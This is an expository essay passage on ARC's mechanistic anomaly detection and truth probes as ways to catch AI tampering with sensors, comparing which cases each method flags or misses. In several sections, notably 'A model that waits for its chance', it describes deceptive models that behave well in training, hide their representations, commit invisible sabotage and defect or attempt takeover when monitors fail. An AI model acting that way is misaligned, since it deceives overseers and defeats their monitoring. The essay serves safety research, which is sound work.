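Suppose the model has four reasons to predict a safe diamond: nobody tries to steal it (0.60), a locked door keeps the thief out (0.25), an alarm scares the thief away (0.14), or someone tampers with the camera (0.01). With ε = 0.02, a plausibly good set must explain at least 0.98 of the behavior, so it can leave out only tampering. With ε = 0.15, it must explain at least 0.85, so it can leave out the alarm, tampering or both, since the other two reasons add up to exactly 0.85. It still can't leave out the door.

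| What produces the new prediction | Score with ε = 0.02 | Score with ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| No theft attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Locked door | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| 50% no attempt, 30% alarm, 20% tampering | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The rule is designed to be pessimistic. If ε is large enough, the set of reasons that really are good is one of the plausibly good sets, so the score can't exceed the share of the prediction that good reasons explain. A high score then means that good reasons explain most of the prediction. This guarantee fails if ε is too small. With ε = 0.005, for example, every plausibly good set would have to include tampering, so a prediction entirely due to tampering would get a perfect score.

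A large ε produces false alarms. On new cases with the same mix of reasons as D, the rule would flag 1% of predictions with ε = 0.02 and 15% with ε = 0.15, counting only cases with a single reason. But the false alarm rate can be far higher than ε. In ARC's example, a behavior has a billion equally common reasons and ε is one in a billion. A plausibly good set can then leave out any one reason, so the rule would flag every ordinary prediction.

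ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, which seems right only if ε is well below the weight of most good reasons. One remedy is to make ε smaller by preparing D more carefully. Another is to have the AI propose a batch of plans whose reasons occur in their usual proportions. Every plausibly good set then explains at least 1 − ε of the batch, even if it doesn't explain a particular plan. Neither remedy is enough when the AI protects the diamond in a harmless but truly new way, which the rule may flag just as it flags tampering.

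### Terms of a sum

The rule works only if the possible subsets are limited. Four reasons have 16 subsets, and leaving out a reason means losing everything it explains on D. ARC warns that choosing a subset must be like choosing terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. Such a classifier could accept every trusted case and reject only x*. It would then explain all of the behavior on D and none of the new prediction, so any x* would score 0.

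The suspicion score for probes failed in the same way when a model stored every fact on its own axis. Both methods look for the most damaging candidate, so both fail if there are too many candidates. The only protection for probes was the hope that truth is more prominent in the activations than the other candidates, whereas the structure of the explanation would protect MAD.

Suppose two sensors each read s + t, where s depends on the diamond, t depends on tampering, and the two vary independently. The covariance of the readings, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is Var(s) + Var(t). If Var(s) is 0.99 and Var(t) is 0.01 on D, an explanation of the sensors' agreement can drop the tampering term and still account for 99% of it. Now take an input on which s is at its average and t is 1 above its average. Both readings are 1 above average, and the diamond term explains none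 of that. Few explanations will separate into terms this neatly, as ARC acknowledges, and how to apply the rule to the others is an open problem.

### What could count as an explanation

A proof would be the strictest kind of explanation, but nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights make diamonds persist. ARC's main candidate is the heuristic argument, which gives a best guess that later arguments can overturn. Its central principle is the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation.

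*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)². But they are related, for example because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, and the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also rule out nearly all the predicted pairs. The same reasoning predicts just as many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of those numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

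A heuristic estimator would be a program that reasons in this way about any quantity, taking a formal description of the quantity and a set of arguments and outputting a best guess. In one of the paper's examples, a small circuit takes three random input bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates outputs 1. Each of those gates does so with probability 3/8, so treating them as independent gives 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because the gates share an input and so usually agree. Adding an argument about the shared input should move the estimate toward the true value. In MAD, the quantity would be how often the model predicts a safe diamond, and the arguments would describe the structure in the network that makes this happen.

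Running the circuit on all eight inputs would also give 0.25, but it wouldn't show why. This is the main reason ARC wants estimates based on analyzing a computation's structure. Such estimates can also handle very rare events. Sampling would take about 2^256 runs to distinguish a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512, whereas a heuristic argument can sometimes distinguish them quickly.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up as averages do, it should accept proofs as arguments, and irrelevant arguments should not affect it. They knew of no estimator with all six, and their own best attempt often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

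A valid argument could make even an ideal estimator's guess worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we have no idea which. Our estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. A safety method based on heuristic arguments therefore has to control where the arguments come from.

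ARC uses cumulant propagation, a more concrete technique, as a working example of a heuristic argument. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The technique starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes approximate cumulants for each layer of the network in turn. Suppose a neuron subtracts one input from another and replaces negative results with 0. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, we can calculate the neuron's average output without running it on any inputs. The difference between the inputs has mean 0 and variance 2, so the average output is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

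Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, defines an explanation differently, as a claim about which parts of a network matter for a behavior and what information they carry. Researchers test the claim by replacing activations with ones from other inputs wherever the claim implies that this should make no difference, then checking whether the behavior persists. To use this for MAD, one could find a claim that passes the test on D, then flag a new input if the same kind of replacement changes the model's prediction. ARC expects causal scrubbing and heuristic arguments to run into similar difficulties.

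### Finding the explanation

Even with a perfect definition of "explanation", researchers would still have to find one for a large network. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano identifies this as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. Interpretability researchers already work on a similar problem. If they found a neuron that fires exactly when the model believes a person is in front of the camera, they would have done most of the work of explaining why it predicts human faces. ARC's task is easier in one respect, because no human has to understand the explanation.

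Christiano hopes to search for the explanation while training the model. A network with 175 billion parameters might have an explanation with no more than 175 billion parameters. No one could read it, but gradient descent might find it. Whenever a training step changed the model slightly, a similarly small change would update the explanation. If explanations were never larger than the models they explain, finding one should take about as much computation as finding the model.

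Explanations can be larger than the model, though. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to describe, yet the explanation of some correlation on the grid might involve the behavior of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano responds with the example of gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally and so create correlations between distant cells. Gliders only cause a large correlation if they often emerge from random starting positions, so a search that simulates as many random cells as the model does should also find them. This argument covers gliders, but the general claim that finding an explanation always takes about as little compute as training and running the model remains a conjecture. Christiano had neither a strong argument for it nor a clear counterexample.

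### Mechanisms that no test can separate

Checking a new case against the explanation could also fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether two clearly different mechanisms could produce the same behavior with no efficient program able to identify which one produced it. The closest example Christiano found comes from number theory.

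The Fermat test for whether n is prime picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Primes always pass. Other numbers usually fail, but the rare Carmichael numbers pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and 560, which is one less than 561, happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor. A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, and n − 1 is always a multiple of n − 1.

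Passing the test corresponds to reassuring footage, primes correspond to a safe diamond, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. Suppose we use an AI to find a large number that passes the test and has some other property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, we may well get a Carmichael number. An AI that could use only the Fermat test would be unable to distinguish it from a prime.

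Better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test starts from the Fermat test and repeatedly halves the exponent. With a = 2, 2^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. So does 2^280, but 2^140 leaves 67, which means that the square of 67 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave 1 or 560 could have squares that leave 1, so 561 is not prime. But Christiano saw no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one, and mathematicians lacked a good test until the 1970s. A training process might likewise find a predictor that relies on two mechanisms without finding a way to tell them apart.

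Christiano knew of no pair of mechanisms that definitely lacks an efficient test. But failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence that such a test always exists, because that claim would have consequences for every kind of computation. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If the claim is false, MAD on its own cannot work, but neither can many alternatives. If no efficient program can recognize tampering, no number of correct labels would teach a reporter to do so, and interpretability would face the same obstacle. In a sense, the model then doesn't know whether the sensor readings are accurate. Christiano resists concluding that this wouldn't be an alignment failure, because the AI would still be carrying out competent plans that disempower people.

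ARC's fallback options all require knowing more about tampering. One is to make the sensors so robust that doing the task honestly is easier than faking it, but people would then have to stay ahead of AI systems that would tamper if they could. Another is to make the sensors just robust enough that nobody tampers with them by accident, then look for signs that the AI is trying to tamper. The third is to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, and check that it does.

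### Does MAD only redefine "knows"?

One critic objected that the approach is unfalsifiable. In a counterexample, the model would predict a safe-looking diamond and know that the diamond had been stolen, while the usual explanation for such predictions still applied. But if the model knows about the theft, the usual explanation is ruled out, so no counterexample can exist. In the critic's view, ARC has defined "the model knows P" as "there is an explanation of the output that starts from P" and then declared the problem solved.

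Christiano replied that the plan could fail in many concrete ways. There may be no suitable notion of explanation, no efficient way to find explanations, or so many sub-explanations that false alarms are unavoidable. He agreed that the plan also rests on a fuzzier claim, roughly that the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening on a new input if every small argument that explains the trusted cases also covers that input. But people often have a clear sense of what a model knows without a formal definition, and they can search for cases that contradict the claim. They can also avoid the word "know" and look for a model that training could plausibly produce and that carries out a complex tampering plan, even though no heuristic argument distinguishes this from normal behavior.

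A finished method could also be tested directly. Researchers could train a model to respond to a hidden trigger and check whether the method detects when the trigger is active. They could also use stories written by a language model in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may lack the correct answer, or it may predict that the character would lie, and researchers could test whether the method distinguishes these cases.

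I no longer find the claim circular once these tests are allowed, but the tests all depend on a definition of heuristic argument that ARC did not have.

Christiano conceded a similar point, that the last step of the plan is hard to judge before the first is complete. The claim is falsifiable in principle, but nobody can test it yet.

### ARC's program in 2026

That definition is still missing. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists MAD as an optional part of the organization's plan. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and doubts that anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set MAD aside while it tries to understand why models perform well in the first place.

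Most of the current work is about estimating how a network behaves on average without running it on samples. ARC conjectures that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling. "Mechanistic" has no exact definition here, but the basic rule is never to assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. This matters for safety because a deceptive model could behave well on every sample and badly elsewhere.

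The clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied cumulant propagation to simple layered networks with 256 neurons per layer. In networks with two hidden layers, the error of their best versions was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although in theory it should again be more accurate in wider networks. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, while sampling would usually have missed such events.

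The guarantees don't extend to trained networks, which MAD has to explain. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because a partly trained network is no longer random. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve the estimates, but it is also about random networks.

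For trained networks, ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it appears. The finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, no efficient analysis could recover the explanation from them, but a record of training might still contain it.

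Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the program as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the program fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In the comments on the post, he adds that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

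Even if estimation worked, part of the original problem would remain unsolved. Christiano imagines asking an estimator how likely an investigation would be to turn up something terrible. The estimated probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would leave nothing for investigators to find. To cover that possibility, the method has to refer to whatever normally causes the observations, such as the diamond itself, as well as to the observations. Christiano has some ideas about how to do this but has put them aside for now, because finding explanations at all is the more pressing problem.

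## Which cases each method catches or misses

Even if ARC had the explanations it wants, and a search for truth-like features worked as Burns hoped, the two methods would flag different inputs. Probes classify statements as true or false, whereas MAD checks how the model arrived at its prediction.

### What each method needs

A disagreement flag works only if the model represents the truth about the new input in a form a probe can read, and the search finds that probe. The truth probe must then conflict with another probe or with the model's own reassuring prediction. The other probes on the list must also rarely be wrong on good inputs, or false alarms will be common.

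MAD needs a way to divide its explanation of the model's reassuring predictions on the trusted set into parts, and an efficient way to check which parts apply to a new input. It doesn't need a truth probe. Bad reasons must account for at most a share ε of the trusted behavior, and most good reasons must account for more than ε. Tampering must also work through a part of the explanation that rarely applies to trusted cases, or through something outside the explanation.

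Nobody can run MAD in this form yet, because ARC can't fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Any claim about what MAD catches or misses is therefore an argument about how a finished version would behave. Experiments can only test simpler anomaly detectors in its place.

Suppose a search has produced two probes for the statement "the diamond is safe". One tracks the truth as the model represents it, and the other tracks what people would believe, but the operators don't know which is which. They consider only plans for which the model predicts reassuring footage, and flag a plan if either probe gives the statement a probability below 0.2.

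### Tampering that people cannot see

Both methods are meant for the case where a thief takes the diamond and doctors the camera feed, and the model represents this but people don't notice. The truth probe might then give 0.03 and the opinion probe 0.97, so the operators would flag the plan.

A commenter on Burns's post raised this case as an objection, because a human-opinion feature that is confident when people are deceived is hard to tell from the truth. But that confidence makes the disagreement between the two probes easier to flag. The probes differ by 0.94 here, but would differ by only 0.47 if people were unsure and the opinion probe gave 0.5.

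MAD should flag the plan as well. Cameras normally show a diamond because they pick up light reflected from one. The Alignment Research Center argues that this explanation no longer applies once a robber has tampered with the cameras. Roger and colleagues built their benchmarks to test this case.

The two methods give different results if every probe the search finds tracks human opinion. All of the probes then give the doctored footage a probability near 1, so the operators see no conflict. Adding more probes of the same kind doesn't change this. It can happen even if the model has all the relevant information, because the model's understanding may have no link to language, as in Burns's example of MuZero, a game-playing program.

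The model's encoding can also prevent a linear probe from working. If the model records the diamond's safety only as the product of three activations that are each 1 or −1, as in the earlier example, no linear probe can classify more than six of the eight possible patterns correctly. Using the suspicion score would find a truth probe that an ordinary search had missed, but in this case there is no accurate linear probe to find.

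When no probe flags a plan, operators can't tell whether the plan is good or the probes have failed. They could stage some thefts and check whether any probe gives a low probability. If none does, the list of probes is useless. But a probe that passes this test may only track what a very careful observer would conclude.

MAD should still flag the theft, because an explanation can refer to any computation in the network, including a product of activations. This is MAD's clearest advantage over probes, though so far only in theory.

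Neither method helps if the model doesn't represent the tampering. In the simplest case, the model has no evidence of it. For example, a thief who has left no trace in the footage or the planned actions may replace the camera feed tomorrow. The model predicts that the diamond will be safe because diamonds usually stay put. The truth probe can only read what the model represents, so it gives a high probability that the diamond is safe. MAD correctly finds that the model reached its prediction in the usual way, so it doesn't flag the prediction.

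Christiano worries about a stranger case, the Fermat test, which both primes and Carmichael numbers pass without anything in the test distinguishing them. The Alignment Research Center gives another example of a hidden fact that affects a result without appearing in the calculation. A grid has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with equal numbers of both. Each entry is a random number if the worker can do the job and zero if not. The grid's determinant, a single number computed from its entries, is almost certainly nonzero if every worker can be given a different job they can do, and is always zero otherwise. Computing it therefore tests whether a full assignment exists without finding one.

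This case weakens the intuition that a network must explicitly represent whatever its output depends on. It isn't a counterexample to Christiano's hope that different mechanisms are always distinguishable, because efficient methods for finding such assignments exist. But if a predictor treated tampering the same way and no efficient test could recognize it, a probe would have no truth feature to read and MAD would have no usable difference to detect.

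### Mistakes in the trusted set

Both methods use the trusted set to define what is normal, so they are vulnerable to mistakes in it. Suppose a dishonest dealer sold the vault's owners some of their stones, and 10% of the "diamonds" in the trusted cases are glass. People labeled all of them as diamonds, but the model represents the difference. A new case then contains another glass stone.

MAD doesn't flag reassuring footage produced by light from glass stones, even though people had a different reason for the footage in mind. That light accounts for 10% of the reassuring footage in the trusted set, so if ε is 0.02, every plausibly good set of reasons has to include it.

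A truth probe would give "there is a diamond on the pedestal" a low probability and the opinion probe would give it a high one, so the operators would correctly flag the case. But the truth probe contradicts a tenth of the trusted labels, so training on those labels would penalize it, and the suspicion score would exclude the probe.

Allowing some exceptions would readmit the truth probe, but also many other probes. In the earlier example of a model that stores every fact on its own axis, allowing up to 6 exceptions among 60 trusted cases multiplies the number of eligible directions by about 56 million. The method is therefore most likely to catch the glass when it uses a short list of probes from a search that ignored the labels. If one of these probes contradicted a label the operators were sure about, they might assume the probe was bad. They could check by having a jeweler test the stone.

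Roger and colleagues' benchmarks can't test this situation, because their trusted sets contain only cases in which every measurement matches the true outcome. The verdicts on human error are therefore based on reasoning rather than benchmark results.

The same reasoning about probes applies if the trusted set already contains a lot of tampering, but MAD's result depends on ε. Suppose predictions on the trusted set are reassuring because nobody tries to steal the diamond (a share of 0.55), a locked door keeps the thief out (0.22), an alarm scares the thief away (0.13), or someone tampers with the camera (0.10). With ε = 0.02, no plausibly good set can leave out tampering, so MAD misses it. With ε = 0.10, a set can leave out tampering but none of the other reasons, so MAD flags only tampering among these four. With ε = 0.15, a set can leave out either tampering or the alarm, so MAD also flags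 cases in which the alarm saved the diamond.

So the operators would have to choose an ε between 0.10 and 0.13 without knowing any of these shares. If tampering were more common than the alarm, no ε would catch the tampering without also flagging the alarm.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested a simpler detector with a contaminated trusted set. They used an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it output an attacker's chosen class whenever a faint pattern is blended into the image. Their detector makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how the loss changes on the new image and on each trusted image. If the network processes two images using the same mechanism, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. The detector therefore treats an image as suspect if its loss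 correlates only weakly with those of the trusted images.

They then added images with the attacker's pattern to the trusted set. One version of the detector averages the correlations over all trusted images, and the other averages them within each class and takes the highest class average.

| Trusted images with the attacker's pattern | AUROC, average over all images | AUROC, best-matching class |
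|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

Keenan and colleagues call this graceful degradation. That is fair for the first version, but for the second, the chance of ranking a backdoored image as less suspect than a clean one rises about fortyfold, from 0.3% to 12.2%. Contaminating 5% of the trusted set with a different kind of trigger made almost no difference to either version, so a contaminated trusted set seems to hide mainly the kind of tampering it contains. Because the detector has no equivalent of ε, the experiment doesn't test ARC's rule for choosing among reasons.

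### Good predictions that look suspicious

Sometimes people can't tell that a good plan is good. A plan for the vault might involve actions so intricate that people have no idea whether the diamond will survive them. The opinion probe then gives a probability of about 0.5. If the diamond is safe, the truth probe gives a high probability, say 0.96. Neither probability is below 0.2, so the operators don't flag the plan.

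If the operators instead turned every probability into a yes or a no with a cutoff of 0.5, they would wrongly flag the plan whenever the opinion probe gave 0.49 rather than 0.51, which might happen for about half of such plans.

The suspicion score has the same problem, because a slight adjustment to the opinion probe can separate the new plan from the good ones. A probability just under 0.5 adds a penalty of about 0.25 for this one contrast pair, or only 0.00025 when averaged over 1,000 pairs. The adjusted probe therefore still looks highly consistent, and the plan gets a high suspicion score. One fix is to count only confident verdicts, such as probabilities below 0.2. Real thefts would still trigger the flag when people are undecided, because the truth probe would give a low probability.

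MAD should flag a hard case only if the model doesn't handle it with its usual machinery, regardless of whether humans are uncertain about it. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave an example in an interview on an AI safety research podcast (Filan, 2023). If a model that has learned to add uses the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has ever seen, MAD should not flag the result.

The reverse can also happen when the model answers an easy question correctly by an unusual route. One test case Christiano proposes for language models is the question of whether at least one of two propositions is true. The first proposition might be true in every trusted case, while only the second is true on a new input. The model correctly answers "yes". Because the answer is obviously right, both probes give it a high probability, so there is no disagreement to flag. MAD flags the answer because the usual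 reason for it is missing.

Tests of simpler detectors support this. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, and Keenan and colleagues both found that anomaly detectors can pick out correct answers that a model reached in an unusual way.

Such a flag isn't always a mistake. A model that got the right answer from a faulty rule will probably get other answers wrong, so a warning would be useful. Roger and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their vault programs. In some, the diamond is safe, but someone has rigged a check so that it would have reported success anyway. A detector for diamonds should pass these programs, while a detector for tampering should flag them. Roger and colleagues thought that either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper, so they excluded these programs, which make up half of all those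 generated, from the data they used to score detectors.

### The perfect replica

A thief might also swap the diamond for a copy that matches it atom for atom. Whether the operators should want the swap flagged depends on why the owner values the diamond. An owner who plans to sell it has lost nothing, but one who inherited it from a grandmother has lost the diamond she owned.

Whether probes catch a swapped diamond depends on the statement they evaluate. The truth and opinion probes agree on "There is a diamond on the pedestal" because it is true and people believe it. People also believe "The original diamond is on the pedestal", which is false. A probe that tracks the truth of this second statement would conflict with the opinion probe, and the operators would flag the swap.

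Whether MAD flags a case depends on which behavior the explanation covers. For ARC, that behavior is footage in which the same diamond seems to persist over time. The usual explanation for such footage doesn't cover swapping the diamond for a replica, however exact, so MAD should flag the swap. ARC even suggests that if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, one could define whatever happened as "not stealing the diamond".

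If the explanation covered only a single frame, MAD would have nothing to flag. A camera shows a diamond at a given moment because a diamond is reflecting light into it, and this is just as true of the copy.

ARC's later thinking seems to point toward this more permissive version. Xu told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but may be there for any reason, so that an AI can defend it in new ways. A thief's perfect copy is also a diamond, and the camera shows it in the normal way, so this version would apparently let the copy pass unless the explanation also covers the diamond's history.

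The benchmark from Roger and colleagues is permissive too. It counts the diamond as safe if any Diamond object is in the vault after all the code has run. A program that replaced the original with an identical one would count as a real positive, so a detector that flagged it would score worse.

For a diamond, this may be a dispute about words. But Xu says the diamond always stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive, and few people would accept a perfect copy in place of someone they love. Operators who care about this would have to use probes to check identity, or use MAD to explain why the same person seems to persist from one moment to the next.

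### A model that waits for its chance

The hardest test is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because this serves some other goal, and defects once it can get away with it. Christiano describes a network that predicts videos but whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. In training, it predicts accurately in order to survive. After deployment, it gives deliberately wrong answers that help a robot rebellion.

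Christiano hopes that MAD could flag those answers, even though they involve the same parts of the network, because a different mechanism makes the outputs vary. On the trusted set, the model's outputs vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. During the rebellion, they vary because its strategy requires different lies.

A former ARC researcher objects that such a model always acts for the same reason, which is to gain power in the long run. This is why it behaves well on the trusted set and also why it later betrays its operators. A narrower definition of "the usual reason" might catch the betrayal, but it could also cause constant false alarms in new situations. The researcher doesn't see why a definition that avoids both problems has to exist.

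A toy model illustrates the dispute. It assigns a value of 1 to cooperating and 10p to attempting a takeover, where p is its estimate of the chance of success, and it takes the action with the higher value. On the trusted set, p never exceeds 0.05, so a takeover is worth at most 0.5 and the model cooperates. When p later reaches 0.8, a takeover is worth 8 and the same formula selects it.

Xu's reply to a similar objection from Filan suggests how MAD could still work. Filan described a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Suppose training covers only the first 40 days. Any explanation of why the model never harms anyone in training has to include the fact that its check of the date always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so that part of the explanation fails and MAD flags the input. This works even if nobody can tell what the model is about to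 do. In the toy model, the corresponding fact is that 10p stays below 1.

This answers the objection in principle. "The model does whatever gains it the most power" explains good behavior only if we add that good behavior gained it the most power in the trusted cases, and that added fact is false when the model betrays us. The objection would still succeed if an explanation could assume that the model behaves well.

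ARC used to be more exposed to this problem. It expected to accept some regularities in a network's computation without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, and it was unclear why "the model tells the truth" couldn't be another. In 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC now intends to explain everything inside a purely computational system and to take only simple facts about the data for granted. "This model always behaves nicely" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model. *Returning to ARC* describes the hope that researchers who understood why a model's predictions were good in training could foresee that they would go bad elsewhere, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

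Xu's answer leads to more false alarms. If MAD flags every fact that held throughout training and then changes, it will also flag a harmless model the first time a date in a new year appears in its input, as Xu acknowledges.

Xu also assumes a trusted set in which the model never does anything bad. A large set provides some assurance. If the model defected at random in three cases per million, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no defection in a million cases. But this reasoning fails if the model waits until deployment to defect, because the new cases no longer resemble the old ones. It also fails if people can't recognize a defection. The former ARC researcher thinks that a deceptive model may already commit small, invisible acts of sabotage in training, and that a trusted set diverse enough to be useful probably can't be free of them. The trusted set would then contain tampering,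 and MAD might not flag a larger betrayal because it resembles the earlier sabotage.

Even a correct flag may not be enough. Operators could shut the system down and retrain it on the case MAD flagged, but sometimes a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or people might be unable to judge what the model should have done.

Probes could also catch the betrayal if operators test the right statement. A model that oversight no longer deters doesn't need to tamper with the cameras, so a statement about what the cameras will show may come too late to be useful. It would be better to test "This plan will leave people unharmed." The truth probe should give that statement a low probability, while the opinion probe should give it a high one.

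But Burns's proposal assumes that the model doesn't try to hide its representations. The commenter who raised the objection about deceived people also worried that a deceptive model might appear to learn its tasks in training and then, once deployed, produce only activations that match what humans would believe. Every probe would then track human opinion, so the probes would agree and nothing would be flagged. MAD might still detect the change, because deliberately producing such activations would be a new mechanism unless the model had done it throughout training.

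The closest tests so far use backdoors, which Christiano suggested as a simple case of two mechanisms in one model. In the most demanding form of his test, the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. Keenan and colleagues trained language models to give a fixed hostile reply when their input contained a trigger, and their detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every setting. That result is encouraging, but a person could spot the hostile reply without a detector. A planted trigger is also simpler than a decision a model reaches by weighing its chances.

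### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "argument" means that the verdict follows from reasoning about how the method should work. All tests of MAD used simpler stand-ins.

| Case | Should operators want a flag? | Probe disagreement | MAD | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering fools people, but the model represents it | Yes | Flags it | Flags it | Argument, with tests on toy sensor tampering |
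| Every probe found tracks human opinion | Yes | Misses it | Flags it | Argument |
| The model doesn't represent the tampering | Yes | Misses it | Misses it | Argument |
| A common human error is in the trusted set | Yes | Flags it if the search ignored the labels | Misses it | Argument |
| Tampering is already frequent in the trusted set | Yes | Flags it if the search ignored the labels | Flags it only if ε is at least as large as tampering's share | Argument; Keenan and colleagues tested contamination on images |
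| People are undecided, but nothing is wrong | No | Silent if only confident verdicts count | Silent if the model uses its usual machinery | Argument |
| A correct answer comes by an unusual route | Usually not | Silent | Flags it | Argument for probes; Johnston and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues tested anomaly detectors |
| A thief leaves a perfect replica | Depends on what the owner values | Depends on the statement | Depends on the behavior to explain | Argument |
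| A model defects when it sees a chance | Yes | Flags it unless the model hides what it represents | Flags it if a fact that always held on the trusted set changes | Argument; tests only on planted triggers |
| Harmless novelty | No | Silent unless a probe misjudges the new situation | May flag it | Argument |

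## Telling harmless novelty from tampering

Harmless novelty causes MAD's most serious false alarms. No trusted set can contain a defense that nobody has thought of yet, and a new way to protect the diamond may be as unusual as a new way to fool the cameras.

In the interview with Filan, Xu uses the example of a meteor heading for Earth. One AI does something unprecedented to deflect it, while another sees that people will be distracted and starts a rebellion. Neither AI did anything like this in training, but the operators want an alarm only for the rebellion.

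### Three routes to a reassuring reading

The Alignment Research Center reduces the problem to a small causal graph with two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both sensors give good readings if the diamond is still there, either because nobody tried to steal it or because a clever defense stopped the theft. The readings can also be good if a robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors. A reassuring prediction can therefore come from any of these three cases.

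Suppose the trusted set contains no robberies. The model may still assign them some probability, so a full explanation of its predictions might give a share of 0.985 to no theft attempt, 0.005 to a prevented theft and 0.010 to faked sensors. The table shows what the ε rule does with a new prediction that depends entirely on one of these three possibilities.

| ε | No theft attempt | Prevented theft | Faked sensors |
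|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| 0.007 | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| 0.020 | No flag | Flag | Flag |

No value of ε flags only the faked sensors, and the middle value flags only the honest defense. Adding trusted cases in which a locked door stops a thief would make locked doors count as normal, but might not help with any other defense.

David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, also doubts that MAD would catch a patient deceiver. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual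 reason" could include this battle and still exclude sensor tampering.

His colleagues agreed that such extreme cases would probably cause false alarms. But Matolcsi expects an alarm whenever a robber brings even a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected that it would take something more outlandish. He isn't sure this disagreement means much, since nobody has an algorithm that could settle it. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first post in his series, an ARC researcher listed MAD's false alarms among the biggest objections.

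Operators could tolerate some of these alarms. Xu describes a simple procedure that flags every mechanism that never appeared in training, has people inspect it, and adds it to a list of approved mechanisms if it is harmless. He estimates that with a million trusted cases, the false alarm rate would be around one in a million as long as new cases come from the same source. That estimate is too low if many mechanisms are rare. If 1,000 of the million cases each involved a mechanism that appeared only once, about one new case in 1,000 would involve a mechanism not seen before.

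The procedure suits situations that change slowly and leave people time to investigate. ARC thinks it may be acceptable for catching deceptive models, where an alarm can trigger closer oversight. But it doesn't help when a robber is already in the vault and the only plan that would work is new.

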